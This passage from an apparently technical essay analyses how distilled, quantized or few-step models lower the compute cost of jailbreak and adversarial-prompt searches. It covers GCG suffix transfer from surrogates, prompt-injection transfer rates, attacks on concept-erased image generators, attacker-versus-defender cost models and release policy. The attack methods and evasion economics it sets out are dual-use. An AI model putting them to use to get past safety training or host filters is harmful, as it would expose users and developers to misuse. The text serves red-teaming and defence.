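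The search can also favor prompts that don't transfer. It selects for a low $L_S$, which can come from a weakness both models share or from a flaw only the student has. In the second case, $\Delta$ is large and the attack fails on the teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) describes this problem in image classifiers that learn robustness from a teacher. The student gains less robustness when few attacks on it also fool the teacher.

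Differences in safety training also affect transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen, which had weaker safety training, than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. Distillation often weakens safety training, so a student may be easy to attack with suffixes that fail on its teacher.

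### Distilling a surrogate on harmless data

The best evidence that distillation increases transfer comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), later published as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak (a way of rewording a request to get past safety training) to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten replies from each model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A prompt's average score on a model measured its strength, and its highest score measured its success.

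To compare two models' representations, they found the 100 nearest neighbors of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model. The similarity of the models is the overlap

$$m = \frac{|G_S\cap G_T|}{|G_S\cup G_T|},$$

where $G_S$ and $G_T$ are the sets of neighboring pairs in the two models. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was sometimes strong between dissimilar ones, so similarity doesn't explain everything. Jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than those written in cipher.

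They then distilled three students from teachers in other families. They trained each student once on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. An attacker could do the same without sending the teacher a harmful request. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5 14B distilled from Gemma 2 27B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

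Transfer rose in all three pairs, both for the fixed collection of jailbreaks and for GCG suffixes found on the students. The main text shows the size of the increases only in plots. Angell and colleagues conclude that greater similarity causes more transfer, but their measure counts only prompts that are strong on the student. Training on refusals may have made the students harder to attack. Only the strongest prompts would then have counted, and those would have transferred better anyway. Comparing these students with one trained on another model's answers would show how much of the gain depends on learning from the target.

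Distillation within a family, such as Llama 3 8B into a 3-billion-parameter Llama, hardly changed the similarity, likely because small models from the same developer have often already learned from the larger ones or from the same data. A developer's own small model may therefore be about as good a surrogate as distillation can produce.

The three surrogates would also save an attacker little computation, because their teachers had only 1.1 to 2.3 times as many parameters. They would mainly be useful against a teacher whose weights are private.

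The saving is larger for image classifiers. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) distilled two classifiers into one small student and used it to attack a third classifier. Altering 10,000 pictures took 33 seconds with the student and 200 with the two teachers together. The altered pictures fooled the third classifier 95 and 96 percent of the time. However, the typical change was about 25 out of 255 per color value, three times the maximum in the standard purification tests, and larger changes make transfer easier. They also didn't test attacks on the teachers.

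### Suffixes from a much smaller model

Attacks on language models work less well when the surrogate is much smaller than the target and was not distilled from it. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on a surrogate and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The success rate rose quickly to 15 percent and then stopped improving, no matter how much more computation the search used.

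The paper's methods section lists the surrogate for this experiment as the DPO version of Tulu 3, with 8 billion parameters, but the results section lists it as Qwen2.5 0.5B. The smaller model fits the numbers much better. The reported efficiency of 0.0049 successes per TFLOP implies roughly 30 TFLOPs per request at a 15 percent success rate, while a direct attack on the Tulu model took 521 TFLOPs to reach a 50 percent success rate.

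Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of the target, but their stopping rule may also have contributed. If each search ended as soon as the surrogate complied, as in their direct attacks, most suffixes stopped improving after a few steps, whatever the budget. Stronger jailbreaks transfer better, so an attacker who kept searching after the first success might get past 15 percent.

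*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives transfer rates for a related attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read. The paper tests GCG suffixes found on Qwen3-4B, either for a single task or for many tasks at once, on other models without further searching.

| Target | Suffix for one task | Suffix for many tasks |
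|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The suffixes transferred far better to a model almost 60 times as large in the same family than to models from other companies, though the test used only 20 pairs of tasks and the closed models date from 2025. A published model distilled from a closed one would probably be a much better surrogate for it than an unrelated open model.

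### Small models as helpers

An attacker who has the target's weights can use a small model without depending on transfer. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, used one to screen GCG's candidates. At each step, a small draft model scores all $B$ candidates, while the target scores only a small random sample. The method compares the two models' rankings of that sample to get an agreement score $\alpha$. The target then checks the draft model's best

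$$n = (1-\alpha)\frac{B}{R}$$

candidates, where $R$ is a fixed reduction factor, and the search keeps the candidate with the lowest loss on the target. The idea comes from speculative decoding.

Each search step against Llama 2 7B ran 3.5 to 4.1 times faster with GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, as the draft. Adding simulated annealing, a search rule that sometimes accepts a worse candidate, raised the speedup to between 5.6 and 6.3 times. But annealing alone gave a speedup of 3.4 to 3.9 times, so the draft model made the annealed search only about 1.7 times faster. Memory use stayed about the same because the target model still had to be loaded. With the draft model but no annealing, the success rate on harmful requests rose from 69 to 81 percent, as measured by a check for refusal phrases.

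It isn't clear how much the draft model's rankings contributed. Of seven draft models, Flan-T5 agreed most with Llama 2 (0.61) but gave the lowest success rate, 57 percent. Sheared-LLaMA, a pruned version of Llama 2, agreed least (0.35) and gave the highest, 91 percent. Unrelated rankings would score 0.5 on average by the formula printed in the paper, so GPT-2's 0.45 would mean no useful agreement. The pseudocode refers instead to the standard rank correlation, where 0.45 would be moderate agreement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dropping candidates helps by adding randomness to a greedy search. If so, dropping them at random might work nearly as well.

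Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues built a surrogate from part of the target model in *Targeting Alignment* (2025). They argue that safety training creates a classifier inside a language model that separates requests to refuse from requests to answer, and that this classifier doesn't need all of the model's layers. To approximate it, they kept the model's early layers and added a simple output layer, trained to predict whether the whole model would refuse. They then ran GCG on this surrogate and tested the resulting prompts on the whole model. The table compares this attack with running GCG directly on the whole model, for Llama 2 7B.

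| | Search on the whole model | Search on half the model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole model | 22% | 70% |
| Time per request | About 850 seconds | About 350 seconds |
| GPU memory | 31 GB | 14 GB |
| Time per success | 64 minutes | 8 minutes |

The last row divides the time per request by the success rate. The shorter running time accounts for a factor of 2.4 in the nearly eightfold saving, and the higher success rate accounts for the rest. The saving comes partly from the smaller size and partly from a change in the goal of the search. This search accepts any prompt that the classifier predicts the model will answer, instead of aiming for a fixed opening. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues think the new goal also saved some of the running time.

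Other models leave less room for improvement. The direct attack already succeeded on 94 percent of requests to Qwen2.5 7B and 91 percent to Granite 3.1 8B. If the running times were the same and the surrogate succeeded on 70 percent of requests, it would cut the time per success on these models by a little under half. Any reply that isn't a refusal also counts as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful.

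An attacker can't build a surrogate from parts of a hidden safety filter, but Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that a model can learn to imitate such a filter closely from its answers.

### When a surrogate pays

Let $c_S$ be the average cost of finding an attack that works on the surrogate, and $t$ the transfer rate. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of a success on the target is

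$$E_{\text{surrogate}} = \frac{c_S}{t}.$$

Searching on the surrogate saves money if this is less than $E_{\text{direct}}$, the cost of a success when searching on the target. The transfer rate must therefore exceed $c_S/E_{\text{direct}}$. For a surrogate 16 times cheaper, the break-even rate is $1/16$, or 6.25 percent.

An 8-billion-parameter target and a half-billion-parameter surrogate have this 16-to-1 ratio. In the earlier example, a successful search on the larger model cost 40 cents. If searches on the surrogate take as many steps and succeed as often, a successful one costs 2.5 cents.

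| Transfer rate | Search cost per success on the target |
|---|---|
| 30% | 8 cents |
| 15% | 17 cents |
| 6.25% | 40 cents |
| 2% | $1.25 |

At the 15 percent transfer rate measured on Qwen3-8B, the surrogate would cut the computation by a factor of 2.4. But more computation didn't help with the other 85 percent, so an attacker who needs one particular answer might never get it from this surrogate. Larger surrogates need much higher transfer rates to break even. The three distilled pairs would need between 43 and 88 percent, so anyone with the teacher's weights might do better to search on the teacher.

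An attacker who distills a surrogate also has to pay for the distillation. If the training examples average 300 tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter student on 57,000 of them would take about as much computation as seven 500-step searches on an 8-billion-parameter model, and would cost roughly $1.40 at the earlier H100 price. The attacker would also have to buy the teacher's 52,000 answers, which could easily cost more than the training. Both are one-time costs that the attacker can spread over many attacks.

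Each attack found on the surrogate also needs a test on the target. If a test costs $v$, the cost per success and the break-even rate become

$$E_{\text{surrogate}} = \frac{c_S+v}{t}, \qquad t^* = \frac{c_S+v}{E_{\text{direct}}}.$$

Testing outweighs the search when $v$ is larger than $c_S$. For someone running the target privately, generating one 256-token reply from an 8-billion-parameter model takes less than a thousandth of the computation of a 500-step search on the small surrogate. But when the search is as short as those in the Qwen3-8B experiment, generating the reply and judging it together take more computation than the search.

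On a hosted model, failed tries can cost far more than the search. If the host suspends an account after 20 blocked prompts, as in the earlier example, and a new account costs $5, each blocked prompt costs the attacker 25 cents. At a transfer rate of 2 percent, a success takes 50 tries on average. If the host blocks every failed try, the 49 failures cost $12.25, compared with $1.25 for the searches. Halving the cost of searching would save only about 5 percent of the total, while doubling the transfer rate would save about half. The attacker would therefore do better to use a larger surrogate that more closely resembles the target, rather than the cheapest one available.

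## What cheaper search does for testers and defenders

Developers and outside researchers also attack models, a practice called red-teaming, to find failures before someone else exploits them. Testers run the same searches as attackers, so a compressed model can also reduce the computation testers need. The main benefit for them is higher throughput, meaning more cases tested in the available time. Running times for attacks on image generators suggest that reusing the results of a search can raise throughput more than using a faster model does.

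### Hours per test suite

*Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes P4D, an early white-box method from 2023 that uses an unprotected image generator to attack a protected one. It adjusts a prompt until the protected model's noise prediction for a half-finished image matches the unprotected model's prediction for the original request. The search for a single prompt took 20 to 30 minutes on two A5000 workstation GPUs, or 40 to 60 minutes of GPU time. A black-box method took three to five hours for the same task.

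Few-step distillation would make P4D's search only 1.2 times faster. Each of the search's 3,000 updates compares predictions at a single noise level and takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so the updates take about 12,000 passes in total. The search generates a full picture only as a check after every 50 updates. With 25 steps per picture and two forward passes per step, these 60 checks take about 3,000 passes. A four-step student that needs one pass per step would cut the checks to 240 passes but leave the compute for the updates unchanged.

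In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed P4D and two other methods that search separately for each prompt. Their own method, unrelated to the older text attack of the same name, fine-tunes a language model to write attack prompts and needs only black-box access to the generator. They averaged the times over four protected versions of Stable Diffusion, with 200 test prompts for each.

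| Method | Training | Running | Total time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | None | 27.5 hours | 8 minutes |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | None | 33.0 hours | 10 minutes |
| P4D | None | 76.5 hours | 23 minutes |
| Trained prompt generator | 13.5 hours | 41 seconds | 4 minutes |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe their generator as nearly a thousand times faster, but that excludes training time. With training included, it was 2 to 5.7 times faster on 200 prompts. The 41 seconds probably covers only writing the prompts, since generating three images per prompt to judge the attacks would take much longer.

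The trained generator didn't always find more failures. For sexual content, it had the highest success rate on three of the four models, but P4D did better on the fourth. For violence, P4D did better on two. The test also rejected prompts containing banned words, which favored the trained generator because it had learned to avoid those words.

### Learning an attack once

An amortized attack pays a large cost once and a small one for each use. If learning the attack costs $F$ and applying it to one case costs $a$, the average cost over $n$ cases is

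$$\frac{F}{n} + a.$$

In *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed these stages on a version of Stable Diffusion from which the ESD method had erased nudity. The CCE attack learns one artificial token, a list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the prompt. Learning it took 656 seconds, or 0.73 seconds per case across 900 cases. UnlearnDiffAtk starts a new search for every case, which took 103 to 1,351 seconds. Two of its five timed searches succeeded, and the other three reached the time limit of about 22 minutes without success.

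Including image generation time, CCE averaged 11.4 seconds per case and UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 906.6, an 80-fold difference. Learning the CCE token took less time than UnlearnDiffAtk's average search for one case, so in this comparison reusing the token saved time from the first case. CCE also succeeded more often on the ESD model, at 85 percent compared with 51 percent.

Peng, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, measured a similar gap for black-box attacks. Their trained prompt writer took 5 to 6 seconds per case, excluding training time, while methods that searched separately for each case averaged roughly 350 to 590 seconds. When they adapted their own method to search this way, it took 346 to 393 seconds, so most of the gap seems to come from reusing the trained prompt writer.

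Few-step distillation could speed up attacks by at most a factor of 14, by the earlier estimate for Stable Diffusion 3.5. That would bring UnlearnDiffAtk from 906.6 seconds per case to 65, still almost six times as long as CCE. The real speedup would be smaller, because UnlearnDiffAtk, like P4D, takes most of its gradients at a single noise level. Reuse therefore matters more than distillation for large test suites, though it can matter less for small ones if learning is slow. By Liu, Zhang and colleagues' timings, the trained prompt generator would need roughly 500 to 1,400 test prompts before it took less total time than the other methods with a 14-fold speedup.

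A faster generator becomes useful again once the attack is amortized. CCE takes 11.4 seconds per case, of which about 10.7 are spent generating and checking images. If a few-step model made this part 14 times faster, each case would take 1.5 seconds.

A tester also has to consider who could use the attack. Someone with the weights can insert an artificial token, but a customer of a hosted service can usually only type words, so a failure found with CCE doesn't prove that some typed prompt would cause it.

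### What 100 GPU-hours can detect

Suppose the attack works on a share $p$ of all possible cases. The chance of finding at least one failure in $n$ independent cases is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this chance to reach 95 percent, the failure rate must be at least about

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The table applies this to a budget of 100 GPU-hours, using Chen and colleagues' times. The rows with a 14-fold speedup are hypothetical.

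| Type of search | Time per case | Cases covered | Smallest failure rate detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate search for each case | 906.6 seconds | 400 | 1 in 130 |
| The same search, 14 times faster | 65 seconds | 5,600 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Reusable token, relearned every 900 cases | 11.4 seconds | 31,600 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Reusable token, pictures 14 times faster | 1.5 seconds | 240,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

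At its 2023 speed, P4D would have covered 100 to 150 prompts, enough to detect failure rates of 2 to 3 percent. Kanwat's GCG test on a repaired guard used 20 items, and a test of that size reliably detects only failure rates above 14 percent.

The last two rows are too optimistic because cases that share a token aren't independent. If the token is a poor one, it may fail on all 900 cases together. Chen and colleagues also used at least ten starting noises per prompt, so their 900 cases contain at most 90 different prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap with an effective sample size,

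$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of cases per token and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With $m=900$ and a correlation of only 0.05, the 31,600 cases are worth about 690 independent ones. The 5,600 separate searches would then be the better test.

Learning more tokens and using each one less often reduces this problem. In a 60-case test by Chen and colleagues, the first token from their attack, SubAttack, worked on an average of 62 percent of cases, and at least one of the first 30 tokens worked on 89 percent.

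False alarms also limit the search for rare failures. Chin and colleagues had people check every picture their detectors flagged. For P4D's attacks on an ESD model, 5 to 7 percent of the nudity flags were wrong. For random-token prompts, which seldom succeed, 31 percent were wrong, and in a test with an erased musical instrument, 96 percent were wrong. A tester looking for a one-in-10,000 failure may therefore have to sort through many harmless pictures, and faster search doesn't reduce that work.

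### Using attacks to build defenses

Cheaper search lets a tester attack each new defense from scratch instead of replaying old attacks. Chen and colleagues did this with SubDefense, a defense built from their own attack. It learns a set of attack tokens and removes their directions from the numerical representation $v$ of every word:

$$v' = v - V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}v,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the attack tokens. At about 488 seconds per token, learning the 100 tokens they usually used takes 13.6 GPU-hours. The table shows how often new attacks succeeded on the ESD model.

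| Attack | Before SubDefense | After SubDefense |
|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.1% | 4.6% |
| SubAttack | 97.6% | 42.3% |
| CCE | 85.1% | 75.7% |

A tester who had time to run only UnlearnDiffAtk might have concluded that the defense had nearly solved the problem. Blocking more than 100 tokens lowered CCE's success rate to as little as 8.9 percent, but it also reduced picture quality.

Chin and colleagues tried a simpler fix, adding the prompts P4D had found to the negative prompt, which is text the generator steers away from. The success rate of new P4D searches then fell in all four tests, but only by 3 to 10 percentage points.

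Developers can also use the search in adversarial training, which repeats it every round, so a faster search allows more rounds in the same time. SubAttack succeeded 21.7 percent of the time against STEREO, an erasure method that trains against attacks, compared with 75 to 100 percent against four models with ordinary erasure. Adding SubDefense lowered the rate to 6.7 percent.

A host can even run almost the same search as an attacker while a customer waits, but with the goal of making the picture safer. The method in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) generates a picture and scores it with a safety classifier. If the score is bad, it uses gradients to adjust both the noise and the numerical form of the prompt, then tries again.

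On one A100, the method reached a safe picture within three rounds, or 20 seconds, for more than 60 percent of a set of difficult prompts. Ordinary generation with the same 50-step model takes 2.5 seconds. The method needs 1.5 to 2 times as much memory, but it adds almost no overhead when the first picture is already safe. If a few-step model made each round 14 times faster, three rounds would take under 2 seconds, which is fast enough for an ordinary service.

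The classifier flagged 1 percent of the final pictures, compared with 43 percent of the unprotected model's pictures, even when that model made ten and kept the safest. A panel of other models, which the search had not optimized against, flagged 5 and 31 percent respectively. Changing only the noise left 20 percent flagged and took about four times as many rounds, probably because the prompt mostly determines what the picture shows.

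This defense is limited by the accuracy of its classifier. Q16, the classifier in the main tests, detected 26 percent of explicit pictures in a separate test, so Peng, Tang and colleagues trained a replacement that detected 95 percent. The search also did well on 50 attack prompts from Ring-A-Bell, though those prompts were not designed to beat this defense. Q16 flagged none of the results, and the panel flagged 8 percent.

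### Do attackers and defenders gain equally?

Making the same search 14 times faster for everyone may help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker may need only one success, while a defender has to find and fix many weaknesses.

Suppose a model has 100 separate weaknesses, and a search finds each one once in 1,000 tries. An attacker who can use any of them needs ten searches on average. A defender who wants a 95 percent chance of finding them all needs about

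$$n \approx \frac{\ln(100/0.05)}{0.001} \approx 7{,}600.$$

At 15 minutes per search and the H100 price used earlier, the attacker pays about $7 and the defender $5,200. A 14-fold speedup lowers these costs to $0.49 and $370. The defender still pays 760 times as much as the attacker but saves far more money, and the attacker could already afford the search. The speedup could let a small testing team afford a thorough test for the first time.

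After finding a weakness, a defender still has to confirm the failure, repair the model and check that the repair hasn't damaged anything else. Adversarial training also has diminishing returns, as Howe and colleagues found with text classifiers. With the example slope of 0.5 used earlier, 14 times as much adversarial training makes an attack take only 3.7 times as many steps. If each step takes a fourteenth as much compute, the whole attack still takes only about a quarter as much compute as before.

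The balance between defenders and attackers is better for a developer who keeps the weights private, because outsiders then benefit from faster search only if they have a good surrogate model.

Testers lose some of their advantage if they test the wrong model to save money. Ziv and Sharif point out that developers routinely ship few-step models as drop-in replacements for their teachers, although researchers developed most safety tests and erasure methods on many-step models. Testing only the student because it is faster would also be a mistake. In their SD3.5 comparison, testing only the student for violence would have made the teacher look safer than it was.

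Attacks found on one model can also fail to expose weaknesses in another. Chin and colleagues tested this on protected versions of Stable Diffusion that differ in their safeguards, not their number of steps. Of the P4D prompts that worked on the ESD model, 95 percent also worked on SLD-MAX, a version that steers away from unsafe content during generation. Only 18 percent of the prompts that worked on SLD-MAX also worked on ESD.

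Attack prompts reused on a different model can do worse than plain requests. Chen and colleagues took UnlearnDiffAtk prompts made for an ESD model with churches erased and tried them on a model with a different erasure method. The prompts succeeded 6 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for plain requests. When transferred, SubAttack's tokens succeeded 93 percent of the time, so reusable tokens may be a better way to screen several related models.

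A tester responsible for both teacher and student therefore needs to search on both. If the student is 14 times faster to search, spending 90 of the 100 GPU-hours on it covers about 5,000 cases. The other ten hours cover 40 cases on the teacher, enough to detect a failure rate of about 7 percent. An even split still covers 2,800 cases on the student and lowers the detectable rate on the teacher to 1.5 percent.

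## Should a release decision count cheaper attacks?

A developer who finds that a gradient-based search takes a fourteenth as much computation on a student as on its teacher could have reason to withhold the student, add safeguards or test it more thoroughly. The difference could also be irrelevant, because an attacker who can download the weights usually has easier methods than searching for inputs.

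### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI tested its two gpt-oss open-weight language models in compressed form before releasing them in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the models have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, with more than 90 percent in a 4-bit format. OpenAI used this format during post-training, the stage that includes safety training. It then tested the released versions, so the published safety results apply to the compressed weights that people download.

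OpenAI tested both models on harmful requests, with and without known jailbreaks. With jailbreaks, the larger model gave unsafe replies 0.7 to 2.1 percent of the time across four categories of harm, and the smaller one 1.8 to 4.0 percent. On average, the smaller model failed about twice as often. Neither test used gradient-based search, so the results show how well the models resist existing attacks, but not how much computation a new attack would take.

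Running the search on the smaller model would reduce memory use more than computation. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The smaller uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and the larger uses 5.1 billion, so a pass through the smaller one takes about 70 percent as much computation. If an attacker expands the weights to 16 bits to compute gradients, they take up about 42 gigabytes for the smaller model, which fits on one H100, and 234 gigabytes for the larger, which needs at least three.

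OpenAI also studied an attacker who retrains the model instead of searching for inputs. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this attacker has technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a large budget, for example seven figures in dollars for GPU time. The team tested only the larger model because it was more capable. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

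On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent, so testing only the released model would not have revealed this ability. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below its threshold for "High" capability. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one internal biology test, lower on the others, and about the same in outside tests. The cybersecurity training made little difference, partly because the original model never refused those tasks.

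Wallace and colleagues also estimated marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. They didn't retrain the competing models, so the comparison probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss. But they warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little. The cost of attacks could fall just as gradually.

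METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent and part of the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how OpenAI tested the model, but they don't know what result would have stopped the release.

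The study is still a good example of how to decide what to test, because it starts from the most effective thing an attacker with the weights could do. The cost of a gradient hardly matters to such an attacker. At the 20 cents per search estimated earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model, a million dollars would buy five million searches.

### Rules for derived models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs. Many compressed models are probably well below this threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOPs at 40 percent utilization,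 and the smaller version took almost ten times fewer hours. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but the threshold alone would leave out most distilled students.

The code could still apply to a compressed model as a version of a larger one. Its glossary says that a model can have many versions, such as ones with different fine-tuning or safeguards, and that a risk assessment should cover the versions that together create the risk, including those in wide use. A quantized copy, or a few-step model with its teacher's architecture, seems to count as a version. It is less clear whether a much smaller student with a new architecture does.

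For versions that do count, companies must describe how the versions differ in risks and safeguards. The safeguards must also be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model. The code doesn't require companies to measure how much computation an attack needs, but that would be one way to show robustness.

A company can skip some of the work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on lightweight capability benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and know of no difference in the model's characteristics or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially. A student will usually meet the benchmark condition easily, since it tends to be less capable than its teacher. But its safeguards could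 still be weaker, and a company that has never attacked the student may not know of the difference.

The code partly closes this gap by requiring a wide safety margin where information is missing. Published evidence also makes it harder to claim that a problem was unforeseeable. But lightweight tests can miss the relevant changes. When Agnihotri and colleagues gave their quantized models multiple-choice tests, they found no clear sign that safety suffered more than general ability. The 11-point rise in deceptive replies appeared only when the 4-bit model wrote its own answers, and that model still followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before. The researchers conclude that developers should check a model's safeguards after quantization and before deployment.

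A model that qualifies as "similarly safe" gets less outside scrutiny. The company no longer has to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release. It may also skip independent evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it may skip publishing a summary of its safety report too. A student that is less capable but easier to attack could therefore get less testing than its teacher.

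NIST's 2025 draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* offers US guidance on the same problem. It mainly addresses a model's original developer, although NIST added material for other companies in the supply chain. The draft cites a definition from a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that includes models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous. But the definition also requires at least tens of billions of parameters, so it would exclude an 8-billion-parameter student however it behaves under attack.

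A release decision also has to count the benefits. In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, points out that open models let people with fewer resources take part in AI research and let users keep their data private. Compression extends these benefits to people with ordinary computers. Withholding a compressed model gives up some of these benefits, so cheaper attacks should count against release only if they change what attackers can do.

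### Why the student needs its own tests

The best argument for counting the effects of compression is that it can change a model's safety as well as its speed. Ziv and Sharif argue that few-step models need their own safety tests, rather than relying on the teacher's. In their SD3.5 comparison, the few-step student produced flagged pictures more often than its teacher did, and it made 77 percent of the pictures that one detector's internal score placed above a high level of severity.

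Even a change in settings can weaken a protected model. After Ziv and Sharif erased nudity from FLUX Dev, the detector NudeNet flagged 8.2 percent of its pictures at the default 50 steps and 10.0 percent at 16 steps. If a company tests an erased model at one setting and serves it at another, the test result may not hold for the version it serves.

This is a reason to test and repair students, but not necessarily to withhold them. Ziv and Sharif compared the weight changes that make a generator faster with those that erase a concept, and found the two directions almost unrelated. Speed and erasure therefore don't seem to conflict directly, at least for the one distillation method and one erasure method they compared. A developer who finds the problem before release can often reduce it with their repair, which takes about five minutes.

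Releasing a quantized version of an open model makes little difference, because outsiders can generally quantize the model themselves. Releasing a few-step version matters more, because few-step distillation is harder to reproduce. Ziv and Sharif distilled FLUX Dev with a relatively light method, but found the adversarial method behind FLUX Schnell too computationally demanding to run. An outsider could therefore get much of the reduction in steps, but perhaps not the same picture quality. If the teacher is closed, outsiders can't copy its weights into a student and can train only on its outputs.

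A developer has more reason to test compressed versions of its model if others are likely to make them. Testing a few common formats before releasing the original would let the developer warn users which ones weaken the model's safeguards. Black Forest Labs could also compare FLUX Schnell with its undisclosed teacher, which outsiders can't do, and publish the result without revealing anything else about the teacher.

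### When an attacker has an easier method

Even if compression makes gradient-based search cheaper, it makes the attack cheaper only if search is the attacker's cheapest method. For one harmful result, the attacker's lowest cost is roughly

$$E = \min\left(E_{\text{template}},\ \frac{F}{n},\ E_{\text{search}},\ \frac{c_S+v}{t}\right).$$

The first term is the cost of a successful attack using ready-made templates. The second is the cost $F$ of fine-tuning the model, spread over $n$ uses. The third is the cost of a successful attack found by searching on the target. The last is the cost of an attack through a surrogate, given by the earlier formula. Some terms don't apply to some attackers. For example, an attacker who can reach the model only through a website can't fine-tune it.

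For someone who runs the model privately, fine-tuning is a strong alternative to searching for an adversarial suffix. An hour on one GPU can be enough, and an hour on an H100 costs as much as 14 searches on an 8-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned model can then answer any number of requests without an odd-looking suffix. A distilled student model makes both search and fine-tuning cheaper, so it doesn't clearly make search more attractive than fine-tuning.

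Templates can cost even less than search, as tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues showed, but a host can block the known ones. Search is more useful to an attacker once those stop working, so a developer who blocks templates but ignores the cost of search would leave out the next-cheapest method.

A better reason to count small costs is that they add up over many pictures. By the earlier estimates, tuning the starting noise for 10,000 pictures would cost about $20,000 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and $1,500 on its four-step student, a difference that could matter to a small criminal group. But attackers who want thousands of pictures also gain the most from a reusable attack. With CCE's artificial token, 10,000 cases would cost about $87, provided that the attacker can insert the token. The saving from few-step distillation therefore matters most to attackers who need many results and can't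 reuse one attack for all of them.

Testers also benefit when search takes less compute, but they benefit most before release. OpenAI's card notes that the company can't add safeguards or revoke access once the weights are public. A tester who finds a weakness after release can help the developer fix the hosted version and the next one, but not the copies people have already downloaded. A developer can get more of the defensive benefit by giving testers the student model a few weeks before everyone else.

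### Five kinds of release

How much gradient costs should count depends on what the attacker can get hold of and what the developer still controls.

When a model is released with open weights and a removable filter, the cost of a gradient almost never limits an attacker. The attacker can delete the filter and fine-tune the model, so a 14-fold saving on search adds little to what they can do. The developer should assess what the model can do after fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The exception is when a company hosts the same open model with its own safeguards. Users can't remove those safeguards, but they can search for attacks on their own identical copy of the model. Because a search costs cents, they are limited mostly by the host's private filter and its limits on accounts.

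Releasing an open student of a closed teacher gives attackers gradients for a model that resembles the teacher, which they didn't have before. That access can matter a great deal, but the price of each gradient matters much less. In the earlier example with suspended accounts, searching makes up roughly a tenth of the attacker's costs whether the transfer rate is 2 or 30 percent, so the transfer rate and the account limits are what constrain the attacker.

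The developer should therefore measure what share of the attacks found on the student also work on the teacher. If the share is high, the developer could, for example, strengthen the teacher, put a different filter in front of it, or delay releasing the student. Making the student slower to search would help very little. If the developer has already published a similar small model, releasing the new student may add little risk, because attackers already have a surrogate.

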